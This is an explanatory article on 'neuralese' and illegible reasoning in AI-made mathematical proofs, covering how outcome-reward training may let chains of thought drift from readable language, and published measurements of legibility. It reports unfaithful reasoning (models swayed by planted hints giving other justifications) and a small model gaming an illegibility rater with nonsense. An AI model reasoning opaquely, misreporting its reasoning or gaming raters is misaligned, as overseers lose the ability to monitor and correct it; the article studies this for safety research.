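# Unreadable intermediate reasoning in AI mathematics, and how far AI proofs can be checked and trusted

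## What is neuralese, and where could it enter an AI-made proof?

Neuralese is an informal name for AI reasoning in a form people cannot read. It has become relevant to mathematics because AI systems now help to prove major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and a system can reach a correct theorem through intermediate work that no mathematician can follow. A computer may confirm that the theorem is true even if nobody knows how the system found it.

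Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They compute each token by doing arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. People use "neuralese" to mean either unreadable vectors or unreadable text, which causes a lot of confusion.

### Origin and two senses of the word

The term "neuralese" goes back to *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017). In one of the paper's experiments, two simulated cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. A small neural network drove each car. At every step, it received its view of the road, its own memory and a message from the other car, and produced an action and a new message. Each message was a vector of 64 numbers. The networks were given no vocabulary and learned what to send as they learned to drive. An observer could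 see that the cars were coordinating, but could not tell whether they were reporting exact positions or only announcing when they entered and left the crossing.

Andreas and colleagues had no bilingual text to learn from, so they treated a vector and an English phrase as translations of each other if a listener would draw the same conclusion about the speaker's situation from either one. This worked well for a colour-naming game but only modestly for driving. When a simulated human listener had to pick which of two road situations a translated message came from, it chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages that humans had written.

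They also considered judging a translation by whether the listener then does the right thing, and gave an example of why that falls short. Suppose one language has a name for every shape, a second has only "few" and "many" to describe the number of sides, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". In their setup, translating "hexagon" as "few" best helps the listener pull the right lever, but it leaves the listener with a false belief about the shape.

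Some researchers still use the word in this first sense. In UniReps' *Neural Babel*, one network turns a rule such as "blue" into a neuralese vector, and a second network uses the vector to identify which objects fit the rule. In discussions of language models, though, the word now refers to what a single network passes to itself. The scenario *AI 2027*, as quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, describes a model whose internal vectors go back into its early layers, so that it doesn't have to turn each thought into a word first. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, which proposes terminology for AI safety researchers, defines neuralese as "arbitrary-depth reasoning in high-dimensional latent space, enabled by recurrence". Latent space is the space of the internal vectors, and recurrence means using the output of one step as the input of the next.

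*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets a numerical threshold for this strict sense, adapting a definition by the researcher Fabien Roger. The threshold is 10,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, that a model can perform one after another before the information has to pass through something a human could understand, such as text. Ordinary reasoning models can perform up to about 500 between one token and the next.

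In the loose sense, neuralese includes text that has drifted from ordinary language. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, reproduces working notes from OpenAI's model o3 that include the phrase "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". People online call this style Thinkish. Andresen distinguishes it from neuralese because a patient reader could in principle parse Thinkish, while neuralese consists of vectors, which are not language at all. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* classifies Thinkish as "linguistic drift", a category that also includes heavy compression, mixtures of human languages and invented jargon, and asks people to stop calling it neuralese.

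The request has had limited success. Friedman (2026), in *"Thinkish" and "Neuralese"*, passed Andresen's distinction on to a mailing list about American English and introduced both terms as ways to describe AI writing, but neuralese in the strict sense is not writing. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, wrote of Claude models seemingly inventing an internal language, but the passage quoted below that claim reports only "illegible reasoning" in a few training environments.

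The strict sense reached the general press in September 2026, after a report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covered the worry that this was a step towards opaque reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 was about as deep as the models counted in *13 Arguments*, doubling its depth gives roughly 1,000 operations, well short of that essay's threshold, so neuralese in the strict sense is a matter of degree.

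### Four layers of an AI-made proof

The first layer consists of the model's internal activations. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes how the model converts each token of its input into a vector, runs the vectors through a stack of network layers, turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token, and draws one token from that distribution. Only whoever runs the model can record the vectors along the way. For a commercial model, that is the developer. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it is anyone with enough hardware. Researchers can tie some patterns in the recorded vectors to recognisable concepts, but they cannot yet extract a line of argument from them.

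The next layer is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem and before its final answer. Models use it because they can do only a limited amount of work in a single pass through the network. *What is neuralese?* compares it to a journal in which the model writes down an intermediate thought, which then becomes input for another pass, much as someone multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 uses scratch paper. Large proof efforts often run many copies of a model as agents, and the text messages these agents send each other also belong to this layer. The messages can become strange, and Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported one case. Developers can normally read this layer, and they depend on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names actions and activations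 as other places to look for harmful behaviour, but notes that the company has so far relied on the chain of thought as well. Outsiders often get only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing, unless the model is open-weight.

The written proof is the argument, in ordinary mathematical language, that the system or its developer gives to mathematicians. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, point out that such proofs follow no fixed list of logical rules. To check one, a reader has to understand each step and accept or reject it. A written proof can be hard to read for reasons unrelated to neuralese in either sense. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and clauses that omit "that", such as "the bound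 the lemma gives". The study looked at conversations, and the effects were smaller in essays, so it is uncertain how far they extend to mathematical papers.

The formal proof comes last, and is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Most formal AI proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that began at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user states a theorem in Lean and supplies either the logical steps or instructions for generating them. A small program called the kernel then checks every resulting step against fixed rules. Anyone with the file can rerun the check, even without understanding the theorem. Most users start from Lean's main library, Mathlib, so that they don't have to build objects such as the real numbers from scratch. Its large community of contributors has already defined the standard objects of mathematics and proved many theorems about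 them.

The layers need not appear in this order. A system can find a formal proof first and write the prose afterwards, or another system can translate the prose into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. Later layers also need not resemble earlier ones. Neuralese in the strict sense occurs in the activations, and would appear in the messages between agents only if the agents exchanged vectors, as the simulated cars did. Drifted text occurs in the chain of thought, though scraps of it can survive into a badly edited paper. Lean rejects anything outside its grammar, so neither neuralese nor drifted text can be a step in a formal proof. A formal proof may still be so long and detailed that a human reader can't follow it.

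### One lemma, several forms

The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*². For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². A readable proof takes a few lines:

> For *n* = 0 there is nothing to add, and 0 = 0². Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². So the claim also holds for *n* + 1, and by induction it holds for every *n*.

Here is how drifted working notes for the same lemma might look. The line is invented for illustration and comes from no model:

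```
odds→sq. 0 ok. wrap L 2n+1, corner in, next sq. carry all n. vantage fine.
```

Someone who knows the right picture can decode most of this. A square of dots with *n* on each side becomes the next square when you add a row of *n*, a column of *n* and one dot in the corner, which together form an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots. "Vantage fine" corresponds to nothing in the picture. It might be filler, or it might have stood for a check that the reader cannot reconstruct.

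In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, the lemma and its proof look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_first_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

`Finset.range n` is the set of numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, so the terms 2*i* + 1 are the first *n* odd numbers. The `zero` line handles the empty sum. In the `succ` case, the Mathlib lemma `Finset.sum_range_succ` splits off the last term, `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds for *n*, and `ring` does the algebra. The Lean proof has the same structure as the prose proof. The commands `simp` and `ring` hide many smaller steps, which Lean generates and the kernel checks.

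The vectors have no readable specimen to set beside the previous three. Printed out, they would be several thousand numbers for each token, with no dictionary to explain what each number stands for, and they would look much the same to a reader whatever the model was working on. Converting the vectors into words also loses information. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a vector of several thousand 16-bit numbers can hold tens of thousands. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares the loss to the definition that disappears when someone digitises a photograph. Some of the lost information may be irrelevant to the argument. But *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025), a survey of latent reasoning (intermediate steps passed on as vectors and never turned into text), cites the view that putting every step into words can be difficult and an unnatural constraint on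 reasoning.

### Legible, faithful and correct

A text is legible if a competent reader can follow it and say what each step claims. A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it states are the ones that produced the answer. A result is correct if it is true, and a proof is correct if its argument establishes the result. Any one of these properties can hold without the other two, as three imaginary attempts at the odd-number sum show.

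Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor believes the answer is *n*(*n* + 1). A model copies the formula, then writes a tidy derivation containing an error and never mentions the professor. Its text is legible, but the stated steps did not produce the answer. The answer is also wrong, because *n*(*n* + 1) is the sum of the first *n* positive *even* numbers. Andresen summarises experiments that found similar behaviour, in which a planted hint influenced models' answers but the models gave some other justification.

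In a second attempt, the model works in private shorthand, leaves out the corner dot each time it enlarges the square, and arrives at *n*² − *n*. If the shorthand carried the calculation, it is faithful, although nobody can read it and the formula is false. In the third, the model fills its working with random words and then gives *n*², which it had memorised. The answer is correct, but the working is neither readable nor faithful. A researcher could get some evidence of this by scrambling the words and seeing whether the answer changes, but there is no direct test for faithfulness, because that would require reading the activations.

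Real models sometimes come close to the third case. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that the open-weight models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final responses. A reader can't easily tell whether such text is faithful shorthand or padding.

How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A developer watching for deception needs a chain of thought that is both legible and faithful. A referee needs a legible written proof but not the chain of thought behind it, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it, and human mathematicians seldom publish their scratch work.

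Even a legible proof may explain little. Exposition is writing meant to make a reader understand a result, beyond establishing that it is true. The induction proof above establishes the lemma but requires knowing the formula in advance, while the picture of the growing square shows where the formula comes from. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that expository writing counts against its author in mathematics, and cites G. H. Hardy on the scorn of "the men who make for the men who explain".

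### Outcome reward

Much of the mathematical skill of current models comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Asperti and colleagues explain that, for a language model, each choice is the next token and the score usually arrives only at the end. In proof generation, a proof assistant can provide this score by reporting whether the proof succeeded, though a developer may also reward single valid steps or a required format.

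An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct. A model that reaches *n*² scores 1 whether it uses the readable argument or "wrap L, corner in", while the tidy derivation of the wrong answer, *n*(*n* + 1), scores 0. Because readability does not affect the score, some researchers expect this kind of training to let a model's working drift away from human language.

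## Why might rewarding only correct results make reasoning unreadable?

An outcome reward depends only on whether the model's final answer is correct. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because nobody has to annotate the intermediate steps and the model doesn't have to copy human proofs token by token. *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* describes a drawback, which is that the working only has to help the model that wrote it reach the correct answer. Many texts could do that, and most of them are not readable.

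Before reasoning models, developers trained mostly on text that people had written or rated. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that training on outcomes doesn't rely on people writing or rating the reasoning, so it may no longer encourage legibility, especially if developers use much more of it. They compare the chain of thought to a model's activations, because this training shapes both only through how they help produce a rewarded answer.

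Whether unreadable reasoning becomes common depends on how well it performs, how rare it was to begin with, and how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior.

### The objective and its optimum

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the version that *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) sets out, training looks for the model π with the highest value of

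> average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over outputs drawn from π. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π puts more probability on outputs that π₀ rarely produces. β sets the strength of the penalty.

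The objective has no separate term for readability. It favors readable text only through the penalty for departing from π₀, which learned from human text and so mostly produces text people can read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes the original model as a "language prior". But the penalty is the same for a clear argument and a string of nonsense if π₀ was equally unlikely to produce them. If π₀ already produced nonsense, the penalty would help preserve it.

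The best trade-off has an exact formula. Let *z* be a trace, meaning one complete chain of thought, and let *V*(*z*) be the chance that it leads to a correct answer. At the optimum, the probability of *z* is

> π\*(*z*) = π₀(*z*) × exp(*V*(*z*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one trace to another. At the optimum this can't improve the objective, so *V*(*z*) − β ln(π(*z*)/π₀(*z*)) must have the same value for every trace, and solving for π(*z*) gives the formula. *EXACT* (2026) works through the algebra and shows that there is only one optimum. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists were using it by 2007. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

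*Z* cancels when you compare two traces. The odds of one against the other are their original odds multiplied by exp(difference in success rate / β). Because β divides the difference inside the exponent, a modest change in β can have a very large effect on the odds.

### A worked example

Suppose the original model writes readable prose in 99% of its traces and shorthand like "wrap L, corner in" in the other 1%. The prose leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and the shorthand 55%. Training multiplies the odds of shorthand, initially 1 to 99, by exp(0.05/β).

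| β | Bonus for readable text | Odds of shorthand multiplied by | Share of shorthand at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | none | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.007% |

Shorthand remains rare with β at 0.05, but the same five-point advantage makes it the majority style with β at 0.01. In the last row, the developer adds 0.10 to the reward for readable text, which turns shorthand's five-point lead into a five-point deficit, and shorthand nearly vanishes. A weak penalty magnifies the effect of any remaining difference in reward, whichever style it favors.

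The example simplifies a great deal, most importantly by fixing the success rates at 50% and 55%, as if training could change how often the model uses each style but not how well it works within one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the formula in this form, with a given expected payoff for each action. If training can instead pick out the individual attempts that succeed, the formula multiplies all correct attempts by the same factor, because each earns a reward of 1. Correct shorthand then keeps its original ratio to correct prose, 0.01 × 0.55 to 0.99 × 0.50, which gives shorthand a share of about 1.1% however small β becomes. Shorthand reaches 60% only if training can improve nothing but style.

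The example also treats style as a single choice, whereas a real trace may have thousands of tokens and can depart from π₀ at any of them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, for a related training method, that abandoning normal reasoning at a fixed fraction of positions incurs a penalty at least proportional to the length of the reasoning. If each token added only 0.01 to the divergence, 10,000 tokens would add 100, and at β = 0.01 the penalty would be 1, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer. In the example, switching completely to shorthand adds only ln 100, or about 4.6, because π₀ already wrote whole traces in shorthand 1% of the time. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046, slightly less than the 0.05 gain in reward.

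Training works from sampled responses, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, and doesn't calculate the optimum over all possible traces. It may stop far from that optimum, and it can't reinforce a style that never appears in the samples.

A weak penalty does not favour shorthand by itself, either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weak penalties combined with equal rewards for correct answers tend to concentrate probability on one kind of output. In the formula, though, equal rewards preserve the original odds, which favour prose. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) find something similar in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* when training simply maximises reward. An outcome's growth depends on its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds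 the average, so the more common of two equally good outcomes can increase its share relative to the other. They studied final outcomes, not styles of working, but if the result carries over, correct prose in the example would start 90 times as common as correct shorthand, and that ratio would grow.

### Where unreadable text could come from

**Useful shorthand.** Mathematicians have often made progress by inventing notation, and a model might do the same. There is some evidence that illegible text can help a model reason. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite an earlier experiment in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. *The unintelligibility is ours* is sceptical that this will lead to a new language, because the new symbols calculus needed were a small addition to existing languages, and Lojban,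 a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, has not featured in important discoveries. One commenter replies that a new language wouldn't have to be invented deliberately, because training adjusts a model's representation of every token as a side effect of whatever else it learns.

Long chains of thought cost money, so some developers reduce the reward as the reasoning gets longer. This length penalty is separate from the reward for correct results, but the two are often used together. Moonshot AI penalised length so heavily in its model Kimi K2 that the reasoning runs to at most a paragraph, according to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*.

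Text that looks compressed may not use fewer tokens, however. DeepSeek's V3.2, which also had a length penalty, drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning goes on. In a puzzle about animals, it abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". *The unintelligibility is ours* found that each full word takes one token and each abbreviation takes two. A longer passage in this style took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The model also made a Chinese spelling mistake that is easy to make on a phonetic keyboard, although the model doesn't type on one. The token counts and the spelling mistake suggest that the model was imitating hurried human notes rather than developing an efficient code. The length penalty might still have made this style more common.

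**Vestigial reasoning.** Some text may survive training even though it does nothing. Suppose "vantage fine", the phrase in the invented notes that matched nothing in the picture, appears by chance in three of eight attempts at a problem, and all three succeed. Training then reinforces those two words along with the rest of the working. Useful text can also become vestigial. A model may need to write out a calculation early in training and later learn to do it in its activations. If the written version then makes no difference to the score, nothing in training pushes the model to drop it. A length penalty would, but it might also encourage denser text.

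Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of selection mathematically. For a trait that anyone can measure from the output alone, such as how often a phrase occurs,

> change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, *s*)

where *s* is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. Evolutionary biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation. The trait need not cause success, only occur more often in the outputs that training makes likelier. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, the reward ignored a trait that went along with quality, and the trait spread anyway. It declined when it went along with poor quality, and it could not spread if no response had it to begin with.

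Their experiment on a language model is less direct evidence for vestigial text. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt and a reward only for correctness. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the habit was useful for earning reward in training.

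Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's working affects its answers. They trained a model on 40 kinds of puzzle, then cut its working short at successive points and checked whether its answer became less likely. By the end of training, the cuts had little effect on 18 of the tasks. Where the working had little effect on the answer and was also uninformative to an outside reader, training the model to answer without any working gave similar or better accuracy. Working that has little effect can still be readable, and on matrix puzzles it was often a vague plan in ordinary English.

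Word use may also drift at random, without any benefit, because nothing corrects it. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about whether this explains the strange vocabulary of OpenAI's o3. One thinks drift is likely because writing "disclaim" twice in a row isn't efficient. Another attributes the extreme repetition to later safety training, but still thinks outcome training had changed the meanings of words.

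Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome training without a penalty for moving away from π₀ places no limit on drift, which they measure by how improbable human-written reasoning and answers become under the model. The expected reward can keep rising, or hold steady, while drift grows without bound. Drift does have a limit in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce a fixed collection of texts. They acknowledge that their proof shows only that outcome training permits unlimited drift, not that it causes drift.

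Another of Sullivan and Koller's theorems has a more worrying interpretation, that limiting drift must also limit reward, but it does not establish that readability reduces accuracy. Their measure of drift includes the answers, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and stopped giving the wrong answers people give would also drift without limit, because those answers would become ever less probable. Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift can occur entirely in the answers. They reply that on problems people get wrong, a correct answer after a typical human argument would mean that the words of the argument had changed their meaning. But the model could also write a better argument in plain English.

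Sullivan and Koller's experiment gives more direct support for drift. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school word problems, either with an outcome reward or by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Other models then tried to predict each trained model's answer from part of its trace, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, traces from outcome training were harder to follow, even between models of similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop writing after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning new skills. That is plausible, but they tested only three small models on one set of problems, so other differences between Qwen and the other two could explain the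 result.

They also repeated each training run with different random seeds. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the outcome-trained models had more trouble following one another's traces than the fine-tuned models did. If the problems favoured one efficient shorthand, the runs should have become more alike. But separate runs could still settle on different abbreviations that work equally well, as two people taking notes often do.

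### What keeps the working readable

Pretraining on human text is the most general influence that helps keep reasoning readable. It gives a model what Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior", a tendency to use words roughly as people do. The factor π₀(*z*) in the formula represents this prior, which also determines which styles the model samples in the first place.

Developers can strengthen this tendency by fine-tuning on readable traces before they use an outcome reward. *Open weight training practices* reports that DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's reasoning for readability and used it to start training R1, and that Qwen3's developers removed incomprehensible examples from their starting set. Yu and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning on good traces made the later reasoning both more important to the answer and easier for another model to use.

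Readable habits can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that new models learn from huge amounts of older models' answers and reasoning. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggests this is one reason the reasoning of recent Claude models looks natural, since Anthropic trained them on data from earlier models whose chains of thought it had optimised directly. Strange habits can spread the same way. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* suspects that later OpenAI models inherited theirs from o3, though nobody outside the company can check.

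Rewarding a model for clear final answers may also make its chain of thought clearer, because the same network writes both. Korbak and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it.

Existing models are poor tests of these forces because their developers seldom reward outcomes alone. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found Claude models more legible than R1 or QwQ, but this does not establish that drift is avoidable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. Readable reasoning in such a model could come from that exposure, from inherited habits or from a natural tendency to stay readable.

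### The comparison with human mathematics

Mathematicians write private shorthand too, and one commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* compares models' working to notes on a phone that only their author could read. But mathematicians also have to communicate with other people. To get a theorem accepted, they have to convince referees, answer questions at seminars and perhaps teach the proof to students. A referee can send back a correct argument because it is too hard to follow. *Tuning chain of thought* proposes putting similar pressure on models by rewarding them for persuading a variety of other models.

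However, referees see only the paper, not the scratch work behind it. Peer review is therefore a precedent for requiring a model to write clear proofs, but not for controlling how it works them out. Even the pressure to write papers clearly is uneven, if Bessis is right that exposition counts against its author.

Human notes probably stay close to ordinary language because their author may have to discuss them with a collaborator, or turn them into a paper months later after forgetting the details. A model usually writes its answer right after its working, with the whole text still available, so it has less need for notes that a stranger could understand. Agents working together on a problem may need to read each other's notes, but they are often copies of one model and may share its habits.

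### When the argument predicts no drift

According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, reinforcement learning made models' reasoning harder to monitor in some earlier studies but left it legible in others. The formula is consistent with both results. Training does not select for shorthand if readable working succeeds at least as often, which seems most likely on problems that resemble ones people have written out many times. The shift towards shorthand is also small if β is large compared with shorthand's advantage. In the worked example, with β = 0.5, shorthand's share would rise from 1% to only 1.1%. A reward for readability also prevents the shift if it exceeds that advantage and the developer can measure readability reliably.

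Vestigial reasoning and random drift can occur even when shorthand is no better than prose, but they depend on other conditions. A useless phrase cannot spread if the model never writes it, and it has no tendency to spread if it is equally common in successful and failed attempts. Drift should stay small if a penalty or repeated fine-tuning on readable text keeps pulling the model back, or if the model already has the necessary skill and training only makes it more consistent, as with Qwen. The second condition is hard to meet in research mathematics, where developers want models to solve problems that the original model could not.

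## How readable is the reasoning that models write today?

Most of the reasoning that outsiders can see is still recognisable English, with some abbreviations, odd words and scraps of other languages. OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented exception. Researchers disagree about how often reasoning becomes unreadable and whether the unreadable parts help the model.

They also see very little of what the strongest models write. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excluded GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. Even invited evaluators may lack access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare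 Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Most published measurements therefore come from open-weight models, and they use exam questions and puzzles rather than research mathematics.

### Legibility scores for open models

The best-known measurement is Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which covers 14 models. To test R1, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. R1 answered each question three times. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read.

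R1 averaged 4.30. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes Jose's averages of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Claude models were easier to read. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility also fell as questions got harder. The drop on harder questions would be a problem for mathematics, where people most need to follow the reasoning on the hardest problems.

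However, much of R1's score seems to have come from the company that hosted the model. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and a faulty set-up can damage its output. Jose had used a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code and questions through another host, Novita.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
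|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. Both hosts appear to have used the same compressed, 8-bit version of R1, so compression probably doesn't explain the difference. Novita's higher accuracy suggests its copy was closer to the model DeepSeek released. Nobody can check this against DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offers R1.

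Jose found the re-run convincing. He replied that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims and that he should have tested the hosts' accuracy before choosing one. He thought his results for Qwen models, which include QwQ, depended less on the host, but he wasn't confident.

The judge is another source of error. Jose had received feedback that GPT-4o gave some reasoning a high illegibility score when it was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and also warns about relying on a language model to detect such reasoning. For example, a judge might penalise a Chinese word even if it makes sense in the sentence.

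Studies also ask their judges different questions. *CLORE* (2026) has three models estimate what percentage of a mathematical solution is "illegible or task-irrelevant", so a clear digression counts the same as gibberish. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning the model needed. A proof attempt written in perfect English that skips the decisive lemma would score well on legibility and badly on coverage. A mathematician would need both legibility and coverage to learn how the model found a proof.

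### Does illegible text help?

To test whether models use the illegible parts of their reasoning, Jose cut off their chains of thought at a legibility threshold and made them answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which he took as evidence that the illegible parts contribute to performance.

But cutting a chain of thought short may also remove readable steps, and it forces the model to answer earlier than usual. To isolate the effect of illegible text, researchers would have to compare this loss with the loss from cutting the same amount of readable text. The 53% figure is stronger evidence that the models needed the later part of their reasoning than that they needed it to be illegible.

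Jose also looked for a link between legibility and accuracy by sampling 100 responses to each of 100 questions. If strange text were a better way to reason, the less legible responses should have been right more often. He found very little correlation overall. On many individual questions the two were correlated, positively on some and negatively on others.

R1's illegible text looks less useful in the re-run. Of the 60 Targon responses that scored 7 or more, 42 had incorrect answers. On questions with an average score of at least 7, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon and 48% on Novita. nostalgebraist concluded that the illegibility was not helping.

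Jose objected that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than readable reasoning. nostalgebraist had only meant to compare it with readable reasoning, and suspected, but did not test, that R1 would have done just as well by stopping when the text became illegible. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since a badly hosted model might write text that helps it less than plain English would but more than writing nothing.

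Researchers can also test whether illegible reasoning can work by rewarding it. One researcher trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, this way on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The reward depended on both whether the answer was correct and how illegible Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the reasoning. Some runs lasted 4,000 training steps, in which the model generated about a billion tokens.

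The model never learned to do mathematics in a form that was both illegible and useful. When the rater had a simple prompt, the model learned to cheat by writing a lot of nonsense and then solving the problem in ordinary prose. The researcher then had the rater pick out the passage that looked most like mathematics and judge only that. The model then wrote filler such as "We using the we utilize these", which was nearly the same for every problem. Its accuracy never came close to that of short, readable reasoning.

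This experiment is directly relevant to mathematics, but its model has 1.5 billion parameters and is far weaker than models that prove new theorems. The researcher warned that a larger model, a better starting point or longer training might succeed. A small model may never try a workable code.

### Readable working that the model does not use

A chain of thought can also be easy to read but have no effect on the answer. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yu and colleagues defined one measure for whether the model uses its reasoning and another for whether a reader can use it.

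Their measure of use is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. Suppose a chain of thought has *T* tokens. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of the model's final answer if it has to answer after the first *k* tokens, and let *p*_T be the probability after all of them. Then

> CIR = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution consists of the probabilities of giving and not giving that answer, and JS is zero if the two distributions are equal. Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the first *n* odd numbers. If it is already 95% likely to answer *n*² before it writes anything, and stays at 95%, its CIR is zero, however good the induction proof that follows. If the probability of answering *n*² is 10% for the first half of the proof and 95% for the rest, the CIR is about 0.2, using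 natural logarithms.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the working is enough for another reader to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The working scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. The test is lenient because the working can omit steps and still point to the answer, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

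Training Qwen2.5-3B on the 40 kinds of puzzle lowered CIR on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Larger gains in accuracy tended to go with larger gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but the correlation with CIR was only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

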